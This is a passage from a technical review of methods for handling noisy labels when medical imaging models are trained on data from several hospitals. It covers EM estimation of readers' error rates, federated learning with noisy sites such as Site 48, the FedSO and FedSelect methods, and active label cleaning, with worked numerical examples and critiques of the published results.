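$$q = \frac{p(x)\,a}{p(x)\,a + (1-p(x))\,b}$$

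Here $a$ is the probability that the readers would give these labels to an ill patient, and $b$ is the probability that they would give them to a healthy one. The M-step updates the readers' error rates as before and retrains the classifier with $q$ as its target.

Suppose a reader from hospital A and one from hospital B, with their hospitals' usual error rates, label the same patient, and the classifier gives a 20 percent chance of disease. If A's reader says positive and B's says negative, the estimated probability of disease $q$ is 83 percent. If they swap labels, $q$ is 28 percent, although a majority vote would be tied in both cases.

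Raykar and colleagues tested the method on 2,115 suspicious regions in mammograms, all with biopsy results. They simulated five radiologists, two good and three poor. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.882 when they trained it on the majority vote and 0.915 when they trained it on the biopsies. This was close to a best case, because the simulated errors matched the model's assumptions exactly and they measured the AUCs on the training data.

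A second test used four real radiologists and held out each case in turn. On 75 breast MRI lesions, the AUC was 0.879 for the joint method, 0.828 for the majority vote and 0.909 for biopsy labels. The joint method's improvement over the majority vote is encouraging, though only 28 of the lesions were malignant.

Estimating the labels and training the classifier together seems to help. In another run on the mammograms, the joint method gave an AUC of 0.905, compared with 0.884 for estimating the labels first and training the classifier afterwards. The scans helped to correct the labels, and the corrected labels helped to train the classifier.

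Real radiologists' errors also violate the assumption of independence. As Raykar and colleagues acknowledge, nearly all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer, so they agree more often on easy cases than the model predicts. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds terms for the difficulty of each case to account for this.

### One label per patient

Raykar and colleagues' method doesn't require every expert to label every case, but in most pooled hospital data no two experts label the same case. Readers at hospitals A and B label only their own hospital's patients, so nobody can count how often the two groups agree. With a single reader, Walter and Irwig's method has three unknowns and only one number to estimate them from, the same identification problem we saw earlier with hospital B's records.

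If the disease looks the same at both hospitals, the scan can partly replace a second reader. A network trained on the pooled data learns how ill patients' scans tend to look. If B's readers label such scans negative more often than A's readers do, the estimate of B's sensitivity falls.

This comparison shows how B differs from A, but not how accurate A is. In the example, A's true label sensitivity is 0.95 and B's is 0.60. The recorded labels would be equally likely if A never made a mistake, B had a sensitivity of 0.63 and a specificity of 0.99, and even the clearest scan left a 5 percent chance that the patient was healthy. To choose between these explanations, the developer needs a further assumption, such as that some scans show the disease beyond doubt.

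The comparison fails if the network can identify the hospital and learn how it labels cases. The network's predictions will then match B's labels, including the wrong ones, and the model will find no errors to correct.

### Prostate MRI from three sites

In *Deep EM with Hierarchical Latent Label Modelling for Multi-Site Prostate Lesion Segmentation*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed HierEM, a method for data with one lesion outline per scan. HierEM treats each outline as an imperfect record of a hidden, correct one. The team used 1,201 sets of images from 850 patients at University College London Hospitals, a public collection of 391 patients, and 1,265 scans from Miami.

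It gives every case its own label sensitivity and specificity, built from three parts. For case $k$ at site $s$, the sensitivity is

$$\text{logit}(Se_{s,k}) = \mu + a_s + u_k$$

where $\mu$ is a mean shared by all sites, $a_s$ is the site's usual departure from it, and $u_k$ allows for a harder or easier case, such as a small or faint lesion. Suppose the shared mean corresponds to a sensitivity of 0.90. A site with $a_s = -1$ would have a sensitivity of 0.77, and a hard case there with $u_k = -1$ would have 0.55. Specificity has the same structure, with its own three terms.

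Shrinkage comes from a penalty on the site and case terms, which grows with their squares:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_s \left(\frac{a_s}{\sigma_a}\right)^2 + \sum_k \left(\frac{u_k}{\sigma_u}\right)^2\right]$$

The smaller $\sigma_a$ is, the more evidence it takes to move a site's estimate away from the shared mean. The site terms must sum to zero. Otherwise, raising all of them and lowering $\mu$ by the same amount would leave every sensitivity unchanged.

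Training begins with the shared sensitivity and specificity near 0.9 and all the site and case terms at zero. At first, the network also learns directly from the recorded outlines, but this influence fades over the first five passes through the data. HierEM then repeats three steps:

1. **E-step:** combine the network's probability for each voxel with the recorded label to estimate the hidden label.
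2. **M-step A:** train the network for five passes with those estimates as its targets.
3. **M-step B:** update the sensitivities and specificities by comparing the estimates with the recorded outlines, subject to the penalty.

For a voxel that the reader left unmarked, the E-step gives

$$q = \frac{p\,(1-Se)}{p\,(1-Se) + (1-p)\,Sp}$$

where $p$ is the network's probability that the voxel is part of a lesion. Take a voxel with $p = 0.7$ at a site with a specificity of 0.99. If the site's sensitivity is 0.4, then

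$$q = \frac{0.7 \times 0.6}{0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.99} = 0.59$$

so the voxel still counts as more likely lesion than not. If the sensitivity is 0.9, $q$ drops to 0.19, because a reader who marks most lesion tissue would probably have marked this voxel. Had the reader marked it, $q$ would be about 0.99 at either site, since false marks are rare.

A patch of 120 such voxels, of which the reader marked half, illustrates M-step B. Without the penalty, the new sensitivity is the sum of $q$ over the marked voxels divided by the sum over all 120. A starting sensitivity of 0.9 becomes 0.84, and a starting sensitivity of 0.4 becomes 0.63. If the network didn't change, further rounds would bring both to about 0.71, which is the 60 voxels the reader marked divided by the 84 lesion voxels that the network's probabilities add up to.

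If the network had given each voxel a probability of 0.9, the total would have been 108 and the sensitivity would have settled at about 0.56. A reader can therefore seem less sensitive simply because the network draws larger outlines around lesions.

### Results on held-out sites

Yan and colleagues compared HierEM with an ordinary U-Net, a network commonly used to outline structures, and with two other ways of training the same network. Bootstrapping mixes the recorded labels with the network's own predictions. Site-EM estimates one sensitivity and one specificity for each site, without a shared mean or case terms. The table gives the average Dice overlap in percent. In the leave-one-source-out tests, the team trained the network on two sites and tested it on the third.

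| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Leave-one-source-out* | | | |
| U-Net | 25.5 | 24.7 | 31.2 |
| Bootstrapping | 26.3 | 21.7 | 31.6 |
| Site-EM | 24.0 | 24.9 | 31.9 |
| HierEM | 28.1 | 27.9 | 32.7 |
| *Trained on all three sites* | | | |
| U-Net | 38.6 | 27.5 | 33.5 |
| Bootstrapping | 38.5 | 26.7 | 33.1 |
| Site-EM | 36.5 | 23.7 | 34.6 |
| HierEM | 39.7 | 29.5 | 35.6 |

HierEM had the highest overlap in all six tests, but it beat the U-Net by only about 1.5 to 3 points on held-out sites and 1 to 2 points when the training pool included every site. All three gains on held-out sites were statistically significant. The evidence for site 1 is weaker than it looks, because the significance test counted 1,201 image sets from 850 patients as separate cases.

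Adding site 1's data to the pool raised the U-Net's overlap there by 13 points, far more than HierEM gained at the site without that data. Yan and colleagues suggest that much of this improvement comes from learning how the site draws outlines. It could also come from learning the site's scanners and patients, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

Results were less consistent on the other accuracy measure, the 95th percentile of the distances between the edges of the two outlines, where lower is better. On held-out data, HierEM reduced it from 22.1 to 20.5 mm at site 1 and from 22.5 to 21.1 mm at site 2, but increased it from 21.1 to 22.8 mm at site 3. Distances this large suggest all the methods often marked tissue well away from the recorded lesion.

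Site-EM did worse than the ordinary U-Net in three of the six tests, by as much as 3.7 points. Estimating error rates without any restraint can therefore be worse than ignoring them. Shrinkage may explain why HierEM avoided this, but HierEM also has case terms, and Yan and colleagues didn't test the two features separately. Each leave-one-source-out test had only two training sites, which provide little information for estimating a mean shared across sites, so the case terms may explain much of the difference between HierEM and Site-EM.

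Case terms could help because a site's sensitivity can depend on lesion size, even when its readers follow the same rule every time. In the earlier example, one team followed the visible edge and the other added 3 mm. Measured against the wider outline, the tighter one includes 24 percent of the volume for a lesion 10 mm across and 58 percent for one 30 mm across, so a single sensitivity for the site can't fit both.

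### What the hidden outline stands for

Nobody knows the correct outlines for these scans, so Yan and colleagues scored every method against the sites' own outlines. Raykar and colleagues could check their estimates against biopsies, but HierEM has had no comparable test. Its higher scores may mean that it found lesions more accurately, or that it learned a compromise between two sites' conventions that happened to fit the third site's outlines.

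Scoring against the recorded outlines could penalise a better model. If a site's readers marked 40 percent of each lesion and nothing else, a perfect outline would have a Dice overlap of only $2 \times 0.4 / 1.4 = 0.57$ with theirs. HierEM's scores on held-out sites are far below 0.57, and also below the overlap of about 0.4 between two human readers, so label errors of this kind can't explain all of the shortfall.

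Yan and colleagues report site sensitivities of 31.5 to 47.3 percent at a specificity of about 99 percent. These sensitivities could mean that readers at the sites leave out more than half of the lesion tissue. But because the hidden outline comes partly from the network, they could also mean that the network draws lesions too large or in the wrong place. The paper also compares sensitivity at this specificity across all four methods, two of which don't estimate label errors, so the range may describe the networks' outlines as well as the readers'. High specificity is easy to reach here because lesions fill such a small part of the scan, and even a reader who marked nothing would score 100 percent.

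HierEM also assumes that labelling errors in neighbouring voxels are independent given the site and the case. But a reader who overlooks a lesion leaves all of its voxels unmarked, and one who draws a tight edge leaves out the whole rim. HierEM counts a missed lesion of 500 voxels as 500 separate errors, although the reader made only one. This inflated count can outweigh the penalty on the case term, which weakens shrinkage exactly where the method has only one outline to use.

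## Finding noisy hospitals when their data cannot be seen

Most of the methods so far assume that one team can process all the records together. Privacy rules often prevent this, and federated learning leaves the records inside the hospitals. A developer who suspects that one hospital's labels are bad therefore can't open its files to check.

### One round of federated averaging

Most real federations train with federated averaging (FedAvg). Each round has three steps:

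1. A central server sends the current model, with parameters $\theta^r$, to every hospital.
2. Each hospital $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples, often for a single pass, and ends up with its own parameters $\theta^r_k$.
3. The hospitals send their parameters back, and the server averages them in proportion to the number of examples:

$$\theta^{r+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, \theta^r_k$$

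Suppose hospital A has 1,000 patients and returns a value of 0.40 for some parameter, while hospital B has 2,000 patients and returns 0.10. The new value is 0.20, closer to B's because B has more patients.

This procedure has the same blind spot as pooled training. If each hospital takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ on all its data, the average is

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\big(\theta^r - \eta \nabla L_k(\theta^r)\big) = \theta^r - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} \nabla L_k(\theta^r)$$

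which is exactly one step on the pooled objective. A hospital's weight is again its share of the examples, whatever the quality of its labels.

When hospitals train longer locally, their models drift apart between rounds and the match is only approximate. Hindawi, Szubstarski and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, connected three sites to train a model that outlines lesions on brain MRI. In preliminary tests, performance dropped abruptly with more than one local pass per round.

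### What the server can see

The server receives only model parameters and any summary figures the hospitals agree to send. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, 2026) points out that many methods for noisy labels need either loss statistics from the whole pool or a clean validation set, and a federation usually has neither. A noisy hospital may therefore go unnoticed until the model's performance gets worse.

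One useful summary figure is the local validation score, which each hospital calculates by testing the shared model against labels it has held back. Those labels have the same faults as its training labels, so a perfect model would score 97.4 percent at hospital A and 90.4 percent at hospital B, where labels are wrong more often. But an imperfect model could also score 90.4 percent at a hospital with flawless labels if its patients' cases were harder to get right. A model that has learned B's mistakes can also score higher there than a perfect model.

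This ambiguity arose in the multiple sclerosis project. At one site, the shared model's outlines had an average Dice overlap of 0.80 with the annotators' outlines, while a model trained only on that site's data reached 0.88. The shared model found more of the marked lesion tissue (sensitivity 0.89 versus 0.85) but also marked more tissue that the annotators had left out. Annotators at the other two sites may draw wider outlines, or the shared model may produce more false positives on this site's scans, which came from three manufacturers' machines while the other sites used only one. Someone would have to look at scans from all three sites to find out.

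The training loss is also hard to interpret, because correct labels on rare diseases can have high losses. *FedRG* points out that each hospital's own data often contain few cases of some diseases.

### Site 48

Pati and colleagues found a badly labelled site in their brain tumour federation. Of its 71 sites, 49 trained as separate clients, and the 16 that had supplied the starting model's data acted together as one more client. The organisers had tried to prevent labelling problems by giving the sites a written protocol with illustrations of common errors, holding interactive training sessions, and supplying software that drafted outlines for neuroradiologists to correct.

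In every round, each site tested the shared model on the 20% of its cases it had held back. Some sites' faults lowered the federation's overall score enough for the organisers to find and correct them during training. They found subtler faults only after training, by searching for sites with unusually low local scores. One such site was Site 48, whose scores were low and unstable throughout, although the average across all sites kept rising.

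The statistical evidence against Site 48 is weaker than the reported p-values, which are below 3 × 10⁻¹², suggest. The test compares the site's average score with the federation's average in each round. Site 48 had 46 cases and held back only about nine for evaluation, so the test mostly shows that the same few patients scored badly in almost every round. A small sample of cases the site had shared provides better evidence, because the organisers could see errors in the outlines.

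The shared model improved even though one small site, Site 48, was badly labelled, and Pati and colleagues present this as a sign that federated learning is robust to bad data. But Site 48 supplied only 0.8 percent of the 5,724 cases at the training sites, and federated averaging gave it about that much weight. Pati and colleagues suggest that the site did little damage because it was small, and say that nobody knows how much better the model would have been without its faulty cases. Finding out would have meant training the model again with those cases corrected or removed.

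Moderate harm would also have been hard to notice. The final model was trained on more than twice as many cases as a preliminary version, but its improvement on scans from sites outside the training was not statistically significant. Pati and colleagues explain that the preliminary model already differed from the reference outlines by no more than human readers differ from each other. When a model is that close to the limit of what the reference can measure, a few mislabelled sites could cancel part of the benefit of new data without a visible decline.

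The organisers checked the scores by hand and recommend automatic alerts for future federations. Software at each hospital would warn the staff when the model's score there was significantly low, so they could inspect the worst cases themselves. This would take little effort and keep the scans private, but hospitals with unusual patients would get warnings too.

### Limiting a noisy hospital's influence

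Researchers have proposed many automatic ways to deal with noisy hospitals. Several rely on the small-loss assumption, applying it to whole hospitals as well as single labels.

ARFL (auto-weighted robust federated learning) gives a hospital less weight in the average if its loss is well above that of the best hospitals. A simple rule of this kind makes the weight proportional to $n_k(c - L_k)$, where $n_k$ is the hospital's size, $L_k$ is its average loss and $c$ is a cut-off above which the weight is zero. Hospital D from the earlier example labels every patient correctly but sees more early disease. Early in training, the losses of hospitals A, B and D were 0.16, 0.32 and 0.26. If the three are the same size and $c$ is 0.40, A gets 52 percent of the weight, B 17 percent and D 30 percent. Plain averaging would give each of them a third, so D loses influence even though its labels are the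 best of the three.

After some warm-up rounds of training, FedNoRo sorts the hospitals into a clean group and a noisy group by fitting a two-component mixture model to their loss statistics. The model treats these statistics as a blend of two bell curves, one for each group. Hospitals in the noisy group then learn partly from the shared model's predictions instead of only from their own labels. The sorting needs a fair number of hospitals, because even with one loss figure per hospital, the two curves have five unknowns (two centres, two widths and the share of hospitals in each group), and many federations have five members or fewer. It also assumes that a clean group exists, which was the difficulty when every hospital had left some findings unrecorded.

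*Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (Jiang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) builds on FedNoRo's sorting step. Hospitals in the noisy group gradually estimate a corrected label for each example and ignore recorded labels with high losses. The server also replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the hospitals' models. For a single parameter, this is the ordinary median. If five equally large hospitals return 0.30, 0.31, 0.32, 0.33 and 0.90, the average is 0.43 but the median is 0.32, so the outlier has almost no effect on the result. This helps if the outlying hospital has bad labels, but does harm if its model differs because its patients do, as with the only children's hospital in the group.

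FedCorr tries to correct the labels. It first identifies noisy hospitals from the local intrinsic dimensionality of the model's outputs, a measure of how many directions they vary in around each example. Within those hospitals, it uses a mixture model of the losses to separate suspect labels from clean ones, then replaces some of the suspect labels with the shared model's predictions. This works only if the shared model is right where the hospital was wrong. If the model gives an ill patient at hospital B a score of 0.775, as it does when the two hospitals' scans look alike, FedCorr could correct a missed diagnosis. But if the model has learned to give early disease a score of 0.25, FedCorr could replace correct positive labels with wrong negative ones.

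A small hospital may have too few examples to fit its own mixture model. In Ye, Huangfu and colleagues' *FedGSCA* (2025), each hospital sends the server the centre, width and size of its two loss curves. The server averages these figures, and every hospital uses the result to sort its labels. If a hospital suspects fewer than 10 percent of its labels, it trains on all of them unchanged. Even with perfect sorting, hospital B would fall just under this limit, because 9.6 percent of its labels are wrong, so it would keep training on all 80 missed diagnoses per thousand patients.

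FedSelect chooses which examples and hospitals to learn from. It estimates each example's importance from how the model's predictions for it change during training, and each hospital sets aside some of its own data to check whether the choices help. The method needs no outside clean data, but if a hospital makes a consistent labelling error, the data it sets aside will contain the same error.

IOP-FL gives each hospital its own version of the model. It combines the shared model with the accumulated direction of the hospital's own updates, which adapts each version to the hospital's scanners and patients, but also to its labels. Hospital B's version could therefore learn to miss ill patients as B does, though B's influence on the other hospitals' versions might be smaller.

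### Six datasets with real disagreement

Most tests of these methods use artificial label errors. In June 2026, Bujotzek and colleagues published a benchmark based on real ones. Five of its six datasets contain outlines of the same image by several readers. They combined these outlines by majority vote or with STAPLE to make the clean labels, and picked one reader at random for each image to make the noisy ones. The sixth dataset, MMIA, uses expert outlines as clean labels and software outlines as noisy ones.

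They divided each dataset among three to five simulated hospitals and trained the same network in four scenarios: all labels were clean, all were noisy, half were noisy at every hospital, or some hospitals had only noisy labels and the others only clean ones. They always tested against clean outlines. The table shows the Dice overlap, in percent, for plain federated averaging. The last column gives the share of noisy labels in the fourth scenario.

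| Dataset | All clean | Half noisy at every hospital | Some hospitals noisy | All noisy | Noisy share when some hospitals are noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDC (chest CT) | 56.4 | 56.7 | 52.6 | 49.5 | 29% |
| RIGA (retinal photographs) | 93.2 | 92.8 | 89.0 | 86.1 | 74% |
| GleasonHD (prostate tissue) | 32.1 | 33.5 | 32.4 | 30.6 | 67% |
| MouseT (mouse tumours) | 92.5 | 92.7 | 91.0 | 90.5 | 33% |
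| MMIS (MRI) | 81.2 | 80.5 | 77.4 | 74.8 | 48% |
| MMIA (MRI) | 68.3 | 61.5 | 63.3 | 63.1 | 69% |

Plain averaging worked well when the noise was spread evenly across hospitals. On LIDC and RIGA, making half the labels noisy at every hospital changed the overlap by less than half a point. Making all of them noisy lowered it by about 7 points on each dataset.

Noise concentrated in some hospitals lowered the score more than noise spread over all of them on five of the six datasets. Bujotzek and colleagues warn against reading much into this because the amount of noise differed between the two scenarios. On RIGA, for example, the concentrated scenario had more noisy labels, which could explain the lower score. But on LIDC, MouseT and MMIS it had fewer, and the score was still lower. On LIDC, the score fell 3.8 points when 29 percent of labels were noisy and concentrated in some hospitals, but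 didn't fall when half were noisy and spread over all of them.

Noise concentrated in some hospitals could be worse than noise spread across all of them if the network can recognise the noisy hospitals. The simulated hospitals in LIDC are groups of scans from different scanner manufacturers, so the network might have learned a separate labelling habit for each. When every hospital has some clean labels, the errors are more likely to average out. However, the scoring may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers averaged the scores over hospitals. LIDC's two noisy hospitals therefore count for half of the result although they hold only 29 percent of the scans. The comparison suggests that concentrated noise is worse but doesn't establish it.

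The benchmark compared plain averaging with four special methods. FedA3I, which represents the weighting approach, separates hospitals that tend to outline too much from those that outline too little, and uses the two groups to adjust the average. These are the Dice overlaps averaged over the six datasets:

| | All clean | Half noisy at every hospital | Some hospitals noisy | All noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
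| Plain averaging | 70.6 | 69.6 | 67.6 | 65.8 |
| FedSelect | 72.1 | 70.7 | 68.6 | 67.1 |
| IOP-FL | 71.3 | 70.9 | 68.0 | 66.8 |
| FedCorr | 66.9 | 67.9 | 66.2 | 64.2 |
| FedA3I | 67.0 | 66.5 | 64.7 | 63.6 |

FedSelect ranked first overall, IOP-FL second and plain averaging third, ahead of the other two methods. FedSelect beat plain averaging by 1.0 to 1.3 points with noisy labels and by 1.5 points with clean ones, so it seems to train somewhat better models in general, and the benchmark gives little evidence that its lead comes from handling noise. FedSelect's best settings used three quarters of the examples at a time but didn't exclude any hospitals.

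Few of the gains were statistically significant. For Dice overlap, only IOP-FL significantly beat plain averaging, and it did so in all three scenarios with noisy labels. Its average gain per case was 1.0 point when half the labels at every hospital were noisy, 0.8 when all of them were, and 0.03 when only some hospitals had noisy labels. The 0.03-point gain has no practical importance, and the test could detect it only because it covered about 3,260 cases. FedSelect significantly improved the detection of separate structures, such as individual tumours, by about one point on the F1 score, but it did so with clean labels too.

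The comparison may also make the special methods look better than they are. Bujotzek and colleagues chose each method's settings by its average validation performance on these same six datasets, while plain averaging had no such settings. A hospital network without trusted labels couldn't tune a method this way.

FedCorr's performance relative to plain averaging depended heavily on the dataset. On RIGA with entirely clean labels, its overlap was only 82.2 percent, 11 points below plain averaging. On GleasonHD it had the best overlap in every scenario. When all labels were noisy, it reached 35.0 percent, compared with 30.6 percent for plain averaging. But readers disagreed most on GleasonHD, so its "clean" labels are the least trustworthy.

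Plain averaging is a sensible starting point for a real federation, and FedSelect or IOP-FL is worth trying if someone can check the result against reliable labels. The evidence doesn't cover every kind of noisy hospital, because picking a random reader for each image mostly mixes different labeling habits, while a real hospital may apply one habit to every patient.

### A second opinion on each label

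A model trained on a wrong label may memorise it and then appear to confirm it. In November 2026, Peng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Second Opinion for Every Label*, proposed FedSO, which judges each label with a model that has never trained on it:

1. Every hospital splits its data into two halves. Federated averaging trains one model, called a teacher, on the first halves and another on the second halves.
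2. Each teacher makes predictions for the examples in the halves it didn't train on.
3. Each hospital compares these predictions with its recorded labels and uses EM to estimate its own class frequencies and transition matrix. From these it calculates the probability that each label is correct, which Peng and colleagues call trust.
4. A final model trains on all the recorded labels, each weighted by its trust.

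The same prediction can lead to different trust at different hospitals. If a teacher gives a patient a 70 percent chance of disease but the recorded label is negative, the trust is

$$w = \frac{0.3\,Sp_s}{0.3\,Sp_s + 0.7\,(1 - Se_s)}$$

This comes to 0.89 at hospital A, whose readers rarely miss anyone, and 0.51 at hospital B. (Both have the same true rate of disease, so class frequencies make no difference here.)

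The transition matrices and the trust values for individual labels never leave the hospital. But each hospital sends the server the sum of its trust values, so the server could calculate an average for each. With accurate estimates, the average would be about 0.97 for A and 0.90 for B, enough to show which hospital to investigate.

Peng and colleagues tested FedSO against fifteen other methods with 20 simulated hospitals. They used ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 47,672 brain CT slices showing five types of bleeding. At every hospital they changed 40 percent of the labels, but the pattern varied. Some hospitals always confused one class with another, while others spread their errors over many classes. They also tested versions of the photographs with real human errors, including CIFAR-10N. Here are some of the results, in percent:

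| | CIFAR-10, artificial errors (accuracy) | CIFAR-10N, human errors (accuracy) | Brain CT, artificial errors (average recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 72.8 | 69.1 | 26.7 |
| Plain averaging with the SCE loss | 81.8 | 79.5 | 29.5 |
| FedCorr | 76.0 | 72.8 | 23.4 |
| FedNoRo | 66.9 | 65.5 | 29.4 |
| FedRG | 83.7 | 78.1 | 43.1 |
| FedSO | 87.8 | 83.5 | 49.3 |

Average recall is balanced accuracy, so random guessing among the five types of bleeding would score 20 percent. FedSO scored far higher than plain averaging but still below 50 percent. On epidural bleeding, the rarest type in the training data, it scored 5.2 percent, compared with 9.6 percent for the strongest competing method.

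The test was a poor match for FedNoRo and the first stage of FedCorr because they look for hospitals with more errors than the rest, and every hospital in the test had the same error rate. The results show that such methods can fail when hospitals differ only in the kind of mistake they make. They provide little evidence about how the methods perform when a few hospitals have unusually high error rates.

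Much of FedSO's advantage on the photographs came from parts of its training other than the trust weights. The final model starts from a network pretrained without labels and uses the SCE loss. With both but no trust weights, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.1 percent, 9.4 points above plain averaging. The trust weights added another 5.7 points. When all hospitals shared one set of class frequencies and error rates, accuracy was 86.6 percent, so estimating them separately for each hospital added about 1.2 points.

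The second opinion is less independent when hospitals make the same mistakes. With artificial errors on CIFAR-10, the teachers repeated about 5 percent of the wrong labels they hadn't trained on. With human errors, they repeated 13 percent, because people tend to confuse the same things.

FedSO also assumes that every hospital labels each class correctly at least half the time. If a hospital never recorded a disease, its label sensitivity for that disease is zero, but FedSO would estimate it at 0.5 or more and treat the hospital's negative labels as more reliable than they are. The method further assumes that a disease looks the same at every hospital, which may not hold when hospitals use different scanners. Peng and colleagues leave that problem to future work. They also acknowledge that an opinion based on the image can't tell a labelling convention from an error.

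## Re-reading labels and testing models source by source

A hospital can ask experts to re-read some of its cases rather than work around bad labels. The new labels can replace wrong ones in the training data or reliably test the finished model. Expert time is scarce, and the two uses need different cases. Experts repairing a training set should read the cases most likely to be mislabeled, but judging a model or a hospital's labels requires a sample chosen without regard to which cases look suspicious.

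### Choosing which cases to re-read

Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, train a classifier on the noisy labels and use it to decide which cases experts should see first. For a case with one recorded label, the score is

$$\Phi = -\log p(\tilde y \mid x) - H(p)$$

Here $p(\tilde y \mid x)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the recorded label, so the first term is the ordinary loss. $H(p)$ is the entropy, which is highest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. Subtracting it moves ambiguous cases down the list. This is done because experts read each case one after another until one label has a majority, and a difficult scan can take many readings.

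Suppose the classifier has three possible diagnoses and gives the recorded one a probability of 5 percent. The score is 2.80 if it gives one of the others 95 percent, and 2.14 if it gives them 48 and 47 percent. Experts would review the first case earlier because it is probably a simple mistake that two new readings can correct.

The entropy term matters much less for yes-or-no labels. If $p$ is the predicted probability of the answer opposite to the recorded one, the score simplifies to $p \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which rises with $p$ when $p$ is above about 0.22. When the classifier's prediction differs from the label, $p$ is above 0.5, so the score ranks these cases in the same order as the loss alone. This may be why Bernhardt and colleagues saw little benefit from the term on chest X-rays and left it out of that test.

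The test used 26,684 X-rays from the ChestX-ray14 collection that radiologists had re-read for a competition, and it treated their readings as the correct labels. The noisy labels, based on the original text-mined ones, were wrong for 12.6 percent of the images. They missed 34 percent of the images with signs of pneumonia, so their sensitivity was close to that of hospital B's labels. Some of the noise was artificial, because where the original label was too vague to translate, the team took the correct label and flipped one in ten. These flips produced 37 percent of all errors.

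Even the simplest version of the ranking raised the share of correct labels to 90 percent with a third of the readings that random selection needed. By a rough calculation, reaching 90 percent means correcting about 680 labels. Only one case in eight is mislabeled, so random selection would have to cover about 5,400 cases, which would take about 6,100 readings even if no reader made a mistake. The ranking would need about 2,000.

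This experiment simulated the new readings rather than having radiologists do them, drawing each new label at random with probabilities based on how confident the original radiologists had been. The simulated readers therefore made independent mistakes, while real colleagues may share a habit that leads them to make the same mistakes, which repeated readings can't reveal.

Bernhardt and colleagues measured the effect of re-reading on model accuracy only with photographs. With 30 percent of the training labels wrong, a network reached 64.1 percent accuracy, compared with 73.6 percent with clean labels. Re-reading about a third of the images raised accuracy to 68.4 percent, or to 70.9 percent when a network pretrained without labels ranked the images for re-reading. A method designed to tolerate label noise reached 67.0 percent without re-reading. Re-reading also keeps suspect cases in the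 training set, whereas the PANDA teams removed them.

The ranking works badly for systematic errors, such as hospital B's missed early cases, because these wrong labels can have a lower loss than correct ones. Radiologists would then spend their time confirming labels that were already right. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors can escape detection, so a developer should reserve part of the re-reading budget for randomly chosen cases from every hospital.

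### What 100 positive cases can show

Random cases also allow a developer to measure a hospital's label sensitivity. Suppose an expert panel re-reads a random sample of hospital B's records and finds 100 patients who truly have the disease, of whom B's readers had labelled 60 positive. The standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{Se_s(1-Se_s)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} = 0.049$$

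which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 50 to 69 percent. At hospital A, where the expected count is 95, the interval is about 89 to 98 percent. A hundred positive cases per hospital are therefore plenty to tell A from B. They are too few to separate a sensitivity of 0.90 from one of 0.95, which would take about 430 per hospital for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

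To find 100 ill patients, the panel has to re-read about 500 random cases if the prevalence is 20 percent, and about 5,000 if it is 2 percent. Re-reading only the cases labeled positive would be faster, but it would leave out every ill patient whom B's readers missed.

The panel can also use the same 500 readings to estimate how often B's positive and negative labels are wrong, then apply those rates to all of B's records, where the share of positive labels is known exactly. This lowers the standard error from 4.9 to about 3.8 percentage points.

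Cases selected by a ranking are no use for estimating the overall rate of wrong labels. In one of Bernhardt and colleagues' tests, 87 percent of the selected images had wrong labels, compared with 40 percent of the whole set.

### How wrong test labels favour the wrong model

Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the test labels first and spending any remaining budget on the training set. Wrong test labels can lower every model's score and change which model scores highest.

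Take the version of hospital B whose readers catch 95 percent of obvious disease but only 25 percent of early disease, with 100 patients of each kind per thousand. One model flags only the obvious cases. Another flags every ill patient and nobody else. Suppose also that hospital A has the same mix of patients and that its readers catch 95 percent of both kinds. The two models then have these accuracies:

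| Labels used for the test | Flags obvious disease only | Flags all disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 90.0% | 100% |
| Hospital A's labels | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Hospital B's labels | 95.4% | 90.4% |
| Both, with twice as many patients from B | 93.1% | 92.7% |

The model that misses half of the ill patients scores 5 points higher than a perfect one on B's labels. It also scores slightly higher on the pooled test, where two thirds of the patients come from B. Separate results for A and B would show that the models' ranking reverses between the two hospitals, and re-reading a sample of cases would show which hospital's labels to trust.

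Bernhardt and colleagues produced the same kind of reversal with photographs. They made 40 percent of the labels wrong in ways that depended on the image, then compared a Co-teaching network with one pretrained without labels. Co-teaching was more accurate when scored against the correct labels (69.9 percent to 65.8) but slightly less accurate against the noisy ones (45.9 percent to 46.5). Re-reading the most suspicious 10 percent of the test images made the two networks' scores equal, and re-reading 20 percent put Co-teaching ahead by 0.6 points. When the errors were random instead, the better model kept its lead, though it shrank from 6.8 to 3.7 points.

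Cleaning a test set can introduce bias. If one of the models being compared is used to select cases for re-reading, experts will check the labels that differ from its predictions and miss the wrong labels that match them. Bernhardt and colleagues advise selecting cases with a separate model, ideally trained on the test set alone, and leaving that model out of the comparison.

### Why a random split flatters a model

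Developers usually test a model on a random part of the pooled data that they set aside. In cross-validation, they repeat this until every part has served as the test set once. The test patients are new to the model, but they come from the same hospitals as the training patients, with the same scanners, patient mix and labelling habits. Anything the model has learned about those hospitals can therefore raise its test score, including their mistakes and the shortcuts that Compton and colleagues found in chest X-rays.

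A leave-one-source-out test removes that credit because the model is trained without data from the test hospital. But the score still depends on how that hospital labels its cases, as with HierEM's held-out sites.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical machine learning*, measured how much random splits overestimate a model's performance at a new hospital. They combined 103,438 electrocardiograms from five sources, three in China, one in the United States and one mainly in Germany, and trained a network to assign 17 labels. They held out each source in turn to represent a new hospital. They used the other four to predict the network's AUC there, first with random splits and then by leaving out one of the four at a time. They then trained the network on all four and tested it on the held-out source to see which prediction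 was closer.

| AUC averaged over the labels | Random splits | Leave-one-source-out |
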